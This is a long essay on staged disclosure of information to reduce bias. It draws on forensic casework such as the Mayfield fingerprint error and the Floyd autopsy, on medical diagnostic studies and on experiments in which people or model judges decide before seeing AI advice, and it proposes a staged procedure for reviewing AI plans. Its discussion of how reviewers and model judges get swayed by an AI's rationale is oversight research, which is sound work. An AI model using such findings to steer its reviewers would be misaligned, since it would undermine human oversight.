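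The UK has gone further and created a regulator for the field. Olckers and Hammatt describe the Forensic Science Regulator as an independent body that produces standards, verifies compliance and gives guidance, and they want something similar for African countries. They also call accreditation the best assurance a court can have that a laboratory meets the minimum standard. That assurance has limits, because the FBI laboratory was accredited when it misidentified Mayfield.

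### Checking accuracy when nobody knows the answer

A laboratory's decision to adopt a procedure shows that its managers thought the procedure sensible and affordable. It is much harder to establish whether the laboratory's findings then became more accurate, because examiners in real cases have no known correct answers to check against. The FBI laboratory told the inspector general that, as far as it knew, it had issued no report containing a fingerprint error between 2004 and 2011. But the Mayfield error was discovered only because the Spanish police were working on the same print and found the man who had left it. Most mistaken identifications would have no second investigation to expose them.

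The FBI also had other examiners blindly verify 16 earlier identifications made in similar circumstances, and they found no false matches. Even if these examiners were always right, finding no false matches in 16 cases is consistent with an error rate as high as 21 per cent.

The best evidence on accuracy in the 2011 review supports having a second examiner repeat the comparison, but it does not show whether the order in which examiners see information matters. In a large study for the FBI, examiners compared prints whose true source the researchers knew. When other participants independently examined the same pairs, as in blind verification, they detected every false identification and most of the false exclusions.

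Laboratories are hard to compare because their rules differ. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* suggests that laboratory policies may affect the conclusions examiners reach. In fingerprint work, for example, FBI examiners could call a comparison inconclusive only when the known print was incomplete or unclear, whereas some other laboratories also allowed this when the doubt lay in the crime-scene print. A laboratory with few inconclusive results may therefore have better examiners, clearer prints or just a narrower definition of "inconclusive".

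Laboratories can invent cases to make up for the lack of known correct answers in real casework. In 2015 and 2016, under the supervision of the University of Twente, the Dutch police submitted 21 invented cartridge-case comparisons to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as if they were real. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, reports that this produced 53 conclusions to compare with the known truth. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that six of Houston's invented fingerprint cases went on to full confirmation, and that examiners identified the right person in all six.

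Tests this small can detect only large problems, since even 53 correct answers out of 53 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 7 per cent. They also measure a laboratory's accuracy under its existing procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of masking. To measure that effect, a laboratory could give the same invented case to different examiners, showing some the suspect's print from the start and withholding it from the others at first. If several laboratories that already create such cases pooled their results for a few years, they could begin to collect the thousands of comparisons that a proper trial needs.

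## When the withheld information was needed

Masking does harm when late or missing information causes errors. Even a large trial with fingerprints would provide little evidence about this harm, because a fingerprint examiner doesn't need to hear about a confession. The harm is likely to be greater in medicine, where doctors treat a patient's story as part of the evidence.

### Why a pathologist needs the story

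Oliver (2017) argues in *The Interpretation of Patterned Injuries in Medicolegal Death Investigation* that forensic pathologists have to weigh the scene and the history, as other doctors do, because a bullet hole often does not show who made it. During an Ebola outbreak, for example, a doctor asks a feverish patient about recent travel to Africa, although the travel leaves no mark on the body. Oliver calls declining to use the history "simple malpractice".

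He cites a study of 630 medical cases in which the history contributed most to the diagnosis in 56 per cent, laboratory tests in 23 per cent and the physical examination in 17 per cent. These figures show what doctors rely on, but not how often they would have been wrong without the history.

An unusual detail in a patient's history sometimes leads to the diagnosis. *History information management strategy for minimising biases and noise* (Shimizu and Dror, 2023) describes a 42-year-old man with an unexplained fever and pain all over his body. He had eaten bear meat on holiday, and this detail led to a diagnosis of trichinosis, a parasitic infection caught from undercooked meat. In another case, the doctor could explain a patient's long-standing dizziness and nerve damage after learning about solvents at the factory where the patient worked. Dror, who helped to create LSU and is a leading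 advocate of masking, thus accepts that context can be essential.

A pathologist has less chance to repeat an examination than a doctor with a living patient, because the body decays, relatives bury or cremate it, and dissection disturbs the tissues it exposes. What she knows at the start therefore affects what evidence she can collect before it is lost. For example, if she knows that someone knelt on a man's neck, she can plan to examine the deep tissues there before she cuts through them.

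The worry about double counting does not rebut this argument, because a court can combine the evidence from a wound and a video later but cannot recover a sample that nobody took.

### George Floyd's autopsy

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes while Floyd lay face down with his hands cuffed behind him. Floyd died, and video of the scene spread around the world. The forensic pathologist who performed the autopsy chose not to watch the video first. *Cognitive bias*, a set of slides by Dror for the National Academies, quotes the pathologist's explanation that he "did not want to bias" the autopsy.

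He could learn little about the restraint from the body alone. According to Freeman and Strömmer, the autopsy found no obvious airway injury of the kind that strangulation can leave. It did find fentanyl, at a level they call therapeutic, and coronary artery disease that was normal for Floyd's age and had caused no symptoms.

Scientific American's *George Floyd's Autopsy and the Structural Gaslighting of America* reports that on 28 May the medical examiner's office said an autopsy "must be interpreted in the context of the pertinent investigative information". The next day, according to ABA Journal's *Even Death Can Be Political*, the county attorney announced that preliminary results showed no physical findings of traumatic asphyxia or strangulation. Michael Baden, a forensic pathologist, remembers thinking that a cover-up had begun. The Scientific American article objects that the phrases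 the media quoted came from the criminal complaint against Chauvin, not from a physician.

Whether or not the pathologist had watched the video by then, the announcement shows how a finding based on the body can mislead the public when it is reported without the circumstances of the death. People can easily take "no physical findings" of asphyxia to mean "no asphyxia", although pressure on a neck does not always leave a visible injury.

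The medical examiner eventually concluded that the death was a homicide. Law360's *Cops Caused Floyd's Death, Forensic Expert Testifies* reports that Lindsey Thomas, a forensic pathologist with 36 years' experience, supported that conclusion at Chauvin's trial after reviewing the medical records, the autopsy report and the videos. The delay therefore did not prevent the examiner from reaching a conclusion that another expert could endorse.

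Freeman and Strömmer nevertheless see the episode as a warning of "potentially disastrous consequences" when investigators withhold the wrong information. They would allow a laboratory to mask the race of the dead person or the assailant. But they insist that the autopsy of someone who dies suddenly in custody must start from the events before the death, and that nobody should hide or ignore those events at any stage.

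Dror and Kukucka had already discussed the case in the paper that introduced LSU-E. They wrote that the decision should also take account of whether the video "might guide the autopsy more than bias it". Dror's slides, which are later than Freeman and Strömmer's letter, repeat that sentence and list the case as an incorrect use of LSU-E. The two sides therefore disagree less about the Floyd case than about the rule. Freeman and Strömmer want a firm rule for deaths in custody, while Dror and Kukucka want someone to weigh guidance against bias in each case.

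LSU-E's three criteria do not help much with that weighing. The video is objective and relevant, which favours showing it early, but it is also highly suggestive, which favours showing it late. None of the criteria directly measures how much an item helps the pathologist decide where to look. A pathologist who followed the advice in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* to examine the body first could make the choice that Dror calls incorrect.

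An autopsy also answers more than one question. The video might lead a pathologist who is checking the neck for bruises to see one in an ambiguous patch of skin, but it is also among the best evidence available on whether another person caused the death.

Neither the letter nor the slides name a test that the pathologist failed to run because he had not seen the video. The case shows how masking could cause evidence to be lost, but it is not a documented example of such a loss.

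### Swapping the people

Freeman and Strömmer use counterfactual questions partly to work out the cause of death. They ask how likely Floyd would have been to die suddenly from fentanyl and heart disease if the police had not restrained him as they did. They treat the competing explanations as adding up to 100 per cent, so the less likely the death was without the restraint, the more likely it is that the restraint caused it. A pathologist who knows nothing about the restraint cannot ask this question.

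The method has a gap because causes can combine. A man with a weak heart might die under a restraint that a healthy man would have survived. He would have lived without the restraint or with a stronger heart. Freeman and Strömmer conclude that fentanyl and heart disease were unnecessary to explain Floyd's death. To support that conclusion, they also need to ask whether a healthy man with no drugs in his blood would have died under the same restraint.

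Their other purpose is to choose what to mask, using the test of swapped identities described earlier. They describe a large, muscular black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman who lies face down in handcuffs. She says she can't breathe, then stops speaking and moving, while bystanders beg him to check her pulse. She dies, and a test finds prescribed fentanyl in her blood. They ask whether her death was a homicide and whether anyone would list the fentanyl as a cause.

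Freeman and Strömmer name Chauvin's job, Floyd's size and race, and the illegal source of his fentanyl as facts that should not have affected the verdict. A case manager could withhold these facts and still disclose the nine minutes of restraint.

But the story changes all of those details at once, along with the dead person's sex, so if the verdict changes, we can't tell which detail was responsible. Some of these details may also matter medically. For example, the weight of the person kneeling affects the pressure on the neck, and a slight person may tolerate less pressure. It would be better to change one detail at a time and give the versions to different pathologists, since someone who reads both can see what the test is for.

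Even then, a difference in verdicts might have a cause other than bias. Dror raises the possibility that pathologists call a death outside custody a homicide but an otherwise identical death in custody "undetermined". He notes that this could be bias in favour of the police, or a side effect of running more tests on deaths in custody. The comparison would therefore have to hold the tests constant too.

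Freeman and Strömmer describe the method as retrospective, and whoever applies it must already know the facts. A laboratory could apply it to closed cases to decide what to mask in future, or have a case manager apply it, but a pathologist who applies it to her own case has already seen any information that should have been masked.

### Reading tests with and without a history

Oliver originally set out to study image quality. He began with a baseline survey of 68 photographs of injuries he considered classic, such as ligature marks and the imprint of a gun's muzzle. The photographs came without case histories. He expected almost all pathologists to agree about them. About 363 people started the survey and 210 finished it. On average, only 72 per cent gave the most common answer, and the figure for individual questions ranged from 25 to 100 per cent.

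He then asked participants why they had departed from the consensus. Most of their reasons concerned ambiguity, and relatively few participants believed a different diagnosis was correct. Several said they would not make a definite diagnosis without a history.

In a further survey, Oliver supplied a short history and laboratory results with 31 photographs of similar injuries. Median agreement per question was 98 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the corresponding questions in the baseline survey. Participants also became more confident.

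This is a large change in agreement, but it does not show that the answers became more accurate. Many of the photographs came from teaching sets and private collections, and Oliver could not independently confirm what had caused the injuries. A history increases agreement whether it informs people or misleads them all in the same direction. In the baseline survey, the most common answer for a set of ice-pick wounds was a double-edged dagger. A false history involving a dagger might have produced near-perfect agreement on the wrong weapon.

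Studies of medical tests can do better, because researchers can often establish who was ill. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests both with and without clinical information. Overall, the information made readings more accurate, and no study found a significant loss of accuracy. The gain was smaller in the ten studies that used patients' actual information than in the six that used plausible invented details, perhaps because invented details fit the test results more neatly.

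A reader who knows that a patient has symptoms might simply lower her threshold for saying "ill", as an examiner might for declaring a match. This would raise sensitivity, the share of ill patients she identifies, but lower specificity, the share of healthy patients she clears. Eleven of the 16 studies avoided this problem by comparing areas under ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of ill patients identified against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every threshold, so a larger area under it means that the reader separates the two groups better. Loy and Irwig also found cases where sensitivity improved without any loss of specificity, so a lower threshold cannot explain all the gains.

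According to Radiology Business, a later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues at the University of Sydney covered 22 studies of diagnostic imaging, of which 15 found that clinical history improved performance on every measure they reported and one found that it reduced performance. The results were less encouraging in more recent studies, which took account of where an abnormality was and whether there were several. These studies found higher sensitivity, lower specificity and no significant change overall, as would be expected if clinical history made readers more willing to report an abnormality.

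As in Thompson's model of convictions, the effect of such a shift depends on the mix of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that knowing the patient's history raises a reader's sensitivity from 70 to 80 per cent and lowers her specificity from 90 to 80 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, she finds 10 more of them and wrongly flags 90 more healthy people. If 500 are ill, she finds 50 more and wrongly flags 50 more.

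The newer studies may have found no overall gain because they asked for the location of the abnormality. Someone who guessed from the history without opening the image would do better than chance at saying who was ill, but would seldom point to the right spot. Part of the gain in the older studies may therefore have come from the history itself and not from better reading of the image. Such a gain is useful if the radiologist's report settles the diagnosis. But if the doctor who ordered the scan combines the report with a history she already knows, she may count the history twice, as the court did with the confession.

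Early information can also draw attention away from something important. *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Small, 2021) describes the evidence on using clinical history to read chest X-rays as conflicting, and notes research suggesting that a patient's history can narrow the reader's search. A radiologist who hears about a cough may study the lungs and miss a broken rib.

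These results do not transfer easily to forensic work. Most patients want a correct diagnosis and have little reason to mislead their doctor, whereas a forensic examiner often hears one side's theory of a crime. The face-recognition experiment with "super-recognisers" suggested that the average effect of context depends on how often the context is true, which a laboratory may not know.

### Four ways to lose needed information

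Information that an examiner needs can't help her if she never receives it, or if it arrives too late to act on or after she has stopped looking. A case manager can also misjudge which information to give her.

The case for staged disclosure is strongest when the alternative is permanent masking. If the doctor treating the man with trichinosis had recorded a first impression and only then heard about the bear meat, she could still have ordered the right test. The delay would have done little harm, provided she was free to change her mind.

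Staging can cause perishable evidence to be lost. A rule that the body must always be examined first doesn't account for when each item of information stops being useful. A laboratory could instead set a deadline for each item, so that the examiner sees it before the last step it could change. A pathologist could examine and photograph the outside of the body, record a finding, and watch the video before starting to cut. She would have an independent first record and could still use the video to plan the dissection. Alternatively, a colleague who had watched the video could request particular dissections without explaining why, which would give her a weaker hint than the footage would.

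Information can also arrive while the evidence is still intact but have little effect because the examiner considers her work finished. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* mentions anchoring, a tendency to fix on noticeable early features and not adjust for what comes later. Participants in the gunshot experiment readily changed their verdicts, but they only had to choose another answer, whereas an examiner with a real case may have to fetch the evidence and start a new search.

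Staged disclosure fixes this only if the procedure requires her to look again, ideally with a specific question raised by the new information. LSU's limits on revising confident judgements could discourage her from doing so. In Oliver's baseline survey, pathologists who were more confident overall were only slightly more likely to give consensus answers, with a correlation of 0.17. A laboratory should therefore not excuse an examiner from a second look just because she felt certain the first time.

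Staging alone does not prevent a case manager from wrongly classing an item as irrelevant, in which case the examiner never sees it. Such mistakes are hard to avoid in medicine, where a fact may become relevant only as the diagnosis develops. For example, few people would have listed a man's holiday meals as essential information before anyone suspected a parasite. For similar reasons, Oliver objects to gatekeepers who control what a physician may know.

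Shimizu and Dror suggest that the doctor gather the information herself. She asks about demographics, risks, exposures, symptoms and the patient's wider circumstances, and uses LSU-E to decide how to order what she learns. This makes her less likely to overlook the bear meat, without relying on somebody else to foresee its importance. Shimizu and Dror concede that the method can be time-consuming, and they report no trial of it.

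Where a laboratory uses a case manager, the examiner needs a way to challenge the manager's selection of information. Dror recommends that pathologists decide which context they need, justify the choice and report what they received. His examples of unsettled questions include who brought a child to hospital and which neighbourhood the child came from. A record of what the examiner received lets others check the selection afterwards, but she also needs to know what is missing while she can still use it. The case manager could give her a list of the withheld items in neutral terms, such as "video of the scene" or "witness statement". She could then request any of them and record why.

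## Experiments in which the reviewer judges before seeing an AI's answer or reasons

Radiologists who use detection software can study a scan before they see the software's marks, or look at both together. Researchers have compared these two approaches in experiments with radiologists, other doctors and members of the public. These experiments come closer to a test of staged disclosure than anything in forensic science, but most of them delay the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer of an AI plan sees the answer at the start and waits only for the reasons.

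Many other experiments record a first judgement without varying the order. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual design, in which participants make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. Researchers can use this design to measure how far the advice moves people, but not whether judging first helped them, because no participants see the advice at the start.

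### Second readers and concurrent readers

Software that looks for small growths called nodules in lung scans is a "concurrent reader" if the radiologist sees its marks while she reads the scan, and a "second reader" if she sees them only afterwards. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review from 2023, includes two studies that compared these arrangements directly. Radiologists found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when the software came second, but they took longer. The review describes concurrent reading as much more practical for radiologists with full schedules. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, likewise describes concurrent reading as faster, with minimally poorer performance.

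*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of seven studies, compares each order with unaided reading but does not establish which order is better. When radiologists read the scans before seeing the software's output, they found between 38 and 86 per cent of nodules, depending on the study, compared with 21 to 73 per cent unaided. When they used the software while reading, they found 80 to 84 per cent, compared with 64 to 72 per cent unaided. The unaided rates differ so much that the scans were probably not equally difficult. Consulting the software second added an average of 78 seconds per scan and using it concurrently saved 11 seconds, but the margins of error were too wide to distinguish either figure from zero.

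Even the 2-point gain may come mostly from a second look at the scan rather than from the order. A radiologist who reads a scan and then checks the software's marks examines it twice, and she could find extra nodules the second time whatever she saw first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give concurrent readers the same extra time.

### The same advice, early or late

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI system gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60 per cent, without explaining why. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then revealed the output and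 could change their answers.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered a suggestion with an explanation, and the experimenters made the suggestion wrong a quarter of the time. In some rounds participants saw the suggestion at once. In others they used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to ask for it. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, and the main published figures combine them.

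Both experiments predate the use of large language models for such advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. The doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven consulted the model from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then gave the model the case and their answers. The model returned its own diagnosis and compared it with theirs. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

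| Task | Advice at once | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays, all findings | 91% correct | 90% correct |
| Dog X-rays, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Dog X-rays, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Meals, all questions | 56% correct | 57% correct |
| Meals, AI right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Meals, AI wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Written medical cases | 85% average score | 82% average score |

The meal figures measure how well people picked the right ingredient to remove, and "judgement first" in the meal rows combines all three designs. The figures for meals when the AI was right are derived from the other two meal rows. The X-ray rows that separate right from wrong advice cover only findings on which radiologists rarely disagree.

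None of the three experiments found an overall difference larger than chance could easily explain. But people who judged first did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, and such opposite effects can offset each other in an average. The difference was clear for wrong advice about meals, but small and within the margin of error for X-rays.

The X-ray scores help show that the flags themselves swayed the radiologists. A finding that scored 61 per cent should look much like one that scored 59, but only the first got a flag. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48 per cent of findings that scored just above the cut-off and 20 per cent of those just below it. Those who judged first reported 40 and 25 per cent. Showing the flags early therefore roughly doubled the gap at the cut-off, from 15 to 28 percentage points. It had almost no effect on the reporting of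 findings that could threaten the animal's life, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those.

### When judging first pays

Whether to show advice early depends on how often the advice is wrong. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *g* the accuracy gained by judging first when the AI is wrong, and *l* the accuracy lost when it is right, judging first raises overall accuracy when

*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *l*

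In the meal experiment, *g* was 19 points and *l* about 5, so the two orders break even when the AI is wrong about 21 per cent of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25 per cent of the time, which is why the totals were nearly equal. The X-ray figures give a break-even point of 33 per cent but are too imprecise to rely on heavily. The real X-ray system was wrong on only 6 per cent of findings, so a radiologist who wanted to be right as often as possible should have looked at its output immediately.

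That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but for AI plans they often won't be. A reviewer who wrongly approves the deletion of hospital records may do far more harm than one who delays a sound migration by a week. If following bad advice is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the same weighting Thompson gave to false convictions, the break-even error rate falls to about 3 per cent for the meals and 5 per cent for the X-rays.

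The doctors' results fit this pattern. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors it assisted, so moving them towards its answers was likely to help. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who had the model from the start scored 8.9 per cent higher than those who answered before using it. This was one of several secondary measures, and the evidence for a difference was not overwhelming (p = 0.026).

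These experiments also measured how long staging takes, which the forensic laboratories did not. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, and those who had the model from the start took 631. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. That is small compared with the 12 minutes per case allowed in the more pessimistic example in the section on probability theory. But in these experiments the software or the doctor held back the advice, so the times don't include any work by a case manager.

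### First answers that held

The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after they saw the AI's output. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5 per cent of the time. The published accuracy figures, which treat the majority opinion of an earlier panel of radiologists as the truth, imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists avoided some of the AI's errors by rejecting nearly all of its answers that differed from their own.

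Radiologists who judged first also seemed less curious about disagreements with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for those who had seen its output from the start. The numbers are small and individuals varied a lot. But those who judged first also called the AI useful for only 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, and often spent little time on its output. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to reopen a job they have just finished. This is the same worry raised earlier about a pathologist who gets the video after the autopsy.

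Confidence may add to the reluctance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 participants' first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were at first, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer, even after controlling for whether each answer was right. LSU makes a confident finding harder to revise. If people already hold on to confident answers, including wrong ones, such a rule strengthens that tendency, perhaps unnecessarily.

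As models improve, reviewers' failure to use good advice becomes a larger part of the problem. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 trial on difficult kidney cases, doctors rarely abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. Assisted doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for unassisted doctors and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone. The trial did not compare giving advice before and after the doctor's first answer, so its results don't establish whether earlier advice would have closed the gap between assisted doctors and GPT-5.

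### First answers that gave way

The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study revised their answers much more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. The 43 who answered before consulting the model raised their average score from 75 to 82 per cent after consulting it. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of them asked the model nothing beyond the required exchange, and all 14 still changed something in their answers.

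Revising an answer can make it worse when the AI's advice is wrong. On the meal questions where the simulated AI was mistaken, people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people in the designs meant to make them think. If those who decided first were initially as accurate as people with no AI, and finished as accurate as people in the other two designs, they abandoned nearly half of their correct answers after seeing a wrong suggestion with an explanation.

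*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a similar effect on numerical estimates. On average, participants moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. A single yes-or-no verdict can't show a partial shift like this, so a plan reviewer who gives only "approve" or "reject" could lose much of her doubt without the record showing it.

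In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), seeing the evidence first gave people some protection from an AI's influence. In the experiment, 278 people rated Amazon products after reading a description, then again after each of two further items, an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews were about equally influential in either position. Once people had formed an opinion from the first of the two items, only the reviews changed it.

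Everyone in that experiment recorded a rating at every stage, so the difference came from the order, not the act of recording. People who read the evidence first were harder to sway. But the researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their tone, and there was no correct rating, so the experiment doesn't show that these people judged the products better.

People also abandoned their first findings in the gunshot experiment and the Mayfield case. People seem to change their minds when later material gives them a way to reinterpret what they have already seen. A story or a model's point-by-point comparison with a doctor's answer does this, but an unexplained flag on an X-ray does not. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. If it is right, a reviewer who reads a well-written rationale is more likely to drop a sound objection than to defend a mistaken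 one, at least while nobody holds her to her first verdict.

### Keeping the answers apart

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a method in which the first judge is never asked to reconsider. A person and an AI judge independently. If they agree, their answer is accepted, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This did better than showing a person the AI's advice in every dataset they tried, and better than showing the advice with an explanation in almost all cases. They attribute the advantage to people's limited ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

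Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, an AI does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A person and the AI will both be right 56 per cent of the time and disagree 38 per cent of the time. If a second person settles the disagreements correctly 70 per cent of the time, the final answer will be right about 83 per cent of the time, which is better than either judge alone. To match this, someone who sees the AI's answer would have to choose the right side in 70 per cent of disagreements. Someone who always sided with the AI would be right in only 63 per cent of them.

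In forensic terms, this is duplication, like blind verification. It needs a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, but it works less well if people and the AI tend to fail on the same cases.

### Models that answer before they grade

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models. They can have the grading model answer the question itself before it reads the answer it must grade. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made models better at grading answers to questions they had answered correctly, but worse when their own answer was wrong.

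Suppose the correct answer to a sum is 42, but the judge works it out as 48. The judge then marks a student's answer of 42 wrong because it differs from 48, and gives full marks to another student who made the same mistake as the judge. A judge that had not committed to 48 might have followed the first student's working and found it sound. Because this method turns mistakes in solving the problem into mistakes in grading, *Do Before You Judge* recommends it mainly for models that usually get the answers right in the relevant field.

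A reliable reference answer can remove this fault. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), which tested models now long out of date, a judge given a correct reference could grade accurately even if it had answered the question wrongly itself. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports limits to this, based on experiments on seven public benchmarks that varied only what a model judge could see. A correct reference helped on questions with a single answer. But when the task was to judge a summary of a news article, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

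This is probably because an article has many good summaries, and a judge who already has one may mark down others for being different. Plans are more like summaries than arithmetic problems, which have one right answer. A reviewer, human or model, who drafts her own plan for moving the hospital's records might reject a safe alternative because it does things in a different order. She would do better to record objections to the plan she was given than to write her own.

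### Instructions are not masks

Text already in a model's prompt can influence its analysis even when the model is told to work independently first. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but doctors had pasted the case and their answers in together. The model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of 29 cases. In 29 matching cases where the model had not seen a doctor's answers, the overlap with those diagnoses was 3 per cent. The gap is very large, but the comparison needs repeating because they made it after noticing the pattern in the transcripts.

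In staged disclosure, a model reviewer should therefore not receive the rationale until its first verdict is on record. A human reviewer's verdict should also stay hidden from any model giving a second opinion.

Telling a model to start from the evidence may still help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on models that review code. In one study, models looking for signs of poor design accepted false premises in the prompt unless told to reason from the evidence first. In another, removing comments that the model could not verify worked better than telling it to distrust them, much as Dror would expect of human examiners.

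The same summary describes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models examined pieces of code for security flaws. The experimenters added details such as who had written the code or what an earlier analysis had concluded. These details affected all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code (their criterion, in Albright's terms) rather than how well they could tell flawed code from sound code (their sensitivity). But in another test, with 100 samples, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

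These experiments add or remove context and do not delay it, so they cannot show whether late disclosure would prevent the bias.

Withholding too much from the reviewer also does damage. In benchmark experiments reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to respect. On question answering and on following instructions, the revised answers were worse than the originals. For instructions, the loss grew with each round of feedback, and it persisted when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints on the answer. What the judge could see mattered more than which of three judges was used, although their prices differed by a factor of at least ten.

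The researchers recorded their predictions in advance, and most of the numerical ones failed, so their theory deserves less confidence than this result. In practice, if the hospital requires both copies of its records to stay available for a month, the reviewer needs to see that rule with the plan. A reviewer who first learns of it from the rationale would already have approved a deletion that broke it, and a model reviewer might even have recommended changes that made the breach worse.

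### Plans and their reasons

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared reviewers who saw a multi-step plan before its rationale with reviewers who saw both together. The closest is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group had to do both. A control group had to do neither.

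Identifying assumptions was the most effective way to stop people relying on the AI too much, and it did not make the task feel more demanding. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse. The experiment did not vary the order in which people saw the AI's reasons, so it provides little evidence about delay. It does suggest that a reviewer could list a plan's assumptions before seeing the reasons for it. For the hospital plan, the reviewer might well write "the archive can be restored", and then notice that the rationale mentions the archive but no attempt to restore it.

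Two papers build a recorded first judgement into a procedure without testing its effect on the people who use it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a research workflow in which a person approves each important choice before seeing any results that depend on it, but does not measure how those people made their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, the evidence for it and their confidence before seeing an AI's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first estimate.

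Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on plans whose flaws they already know. One group of reviewers would see each plan with its rationale, a second would record a verdict on the plan before seeing the rationale, and a third would never see the rationale. Some sound plans should look dangerous until the reviewer learns a fact that only the rationale contains. Otherwise the experiment would not show how often reviewers reject sound plans because the rationale was withheld. Some flawed plans should have persuasive rationales.

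The results would have to be scored by people or against fixed criteria. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on when teams got access to AI during a creative task, a large panel of model judges detected the overall effect of having AI but missed the effect of when the teams got it.

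## A staged procedure for reviewing AI plans, and where the comparison fails

The procedure set out here is an untested proposal, assembled from the forensic methods and the experiments on AI advice. It suits plans that someone must approve as a whole before the first step runs, like the hospital's database migration. Most of the forensic roles have a counterpart:

| Forensic laboratory | Review of a plan |
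|---|---|
| Trace evidence | The plan, meaning the steps and what each one does |
| Reference material | The facts and predictions in the rationale |
| A confession | The proposer's assurances, its name and its stated confidence |
| Examiner | Reviewer |
| Case manager | A person or program that divides the rationale and releases it in parts |
| Blind verification | A fresh reviewer who does not know the first verdict |
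| Court | Whoever combines the verdict with other evidence, often nobody |

A rationale as a whole resembles the suspect's sample, but some of its statements are more like the confession, and a procedure can treat those statements differently.

### Dividing the rationale

The table divides what the hospital's proposer might write into four parts and gives each part invented ratings on the worksheet scales that Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed for laboratories. On each scale, 1 is good and 5 is bad.

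| Part of the rationale | Example | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts needed to read the plan | The archive also holds the 90 nightly backups on disk B, and staff restored one on Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | After the copy, both databases will contain the same number of records | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Arguments for approval | Two live copies are a security risk, so the old one should go on Sunday | 4 | 4 | 2 |
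| Identity and confidence | The hospital's most reliable agent wrote the plan and is 98 per cent sure of it | 5 | 3 | 4 |

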